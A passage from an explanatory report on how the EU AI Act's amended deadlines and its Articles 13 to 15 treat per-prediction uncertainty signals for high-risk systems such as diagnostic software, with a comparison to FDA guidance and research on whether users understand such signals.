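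The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers amended the Act that year. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that eight categories of stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, now have until 2 December 2027. The deadline is August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which probably includes much diagnostic software. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

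According to Mills, the amendment left the oversight duties for the eight categories unchanged. The amendment also did not delay a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which took effect on 2 August 2026. That notice doesn't include information about how far to trust a particular answer.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Its requirements for uncertainty signals, however, are fairly limited.

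### What the rules ask developers to show

Three articles of the Act, as published in 2024, bear on what a person sees when checking a prediction:

| Article | What it requires | Uncertainty for each prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| 13, information for organisations that use the system | Instructions that state its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it | Not explicitly |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | Not explicitly |
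| 15, accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the measures stated in the instructions | No, only overall performance |

A developer could meet the duty to state accuracy with a single figure for the whole system, such as 94%. But in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, only signals for each case, not an overall figure, led to significantly better decisions than people made alone.

The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy comes closer to a warning about unfamiliar inputs. The developer of a skin classifier might state in the instructions that it performs worse on children. But the doctor would have to remember this when a child came in, and the developer can't list a disease they didn't think of.

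Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best legal argument for showing uncertainty case by case, because the right to override a system is of little use to someone who can't tell which outputs are doubtful. The article also calls for people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A developer could argue that training and clear instructions are enough, and the text allows both readings. The duties don't apply yet, so regulators have had little occasion to choose between them.

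The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products and publishes guidance for their developers. This guidance is advisory, so it does not by itself require developers to show uncertainty for each prediction, or even overall performance figures. The FDA can still ask for evidence when it reviews a particular device.

A law that only required developers to display uncertainty might achieve little. The nurse-scheduling tool's uncertainty band, which had an explanatory note beside it, would have satisfied such a law, but most of the answers about uncertainty were still wrong. A stricter law could require developers to test whether the intended users understand the signal and make better decisions with it. Regulators would have limited research to draw on. Förster and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on uncertainty and explainable AI and found that researchers have made little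 effort to explain a model's uncertainty effectively to its users.
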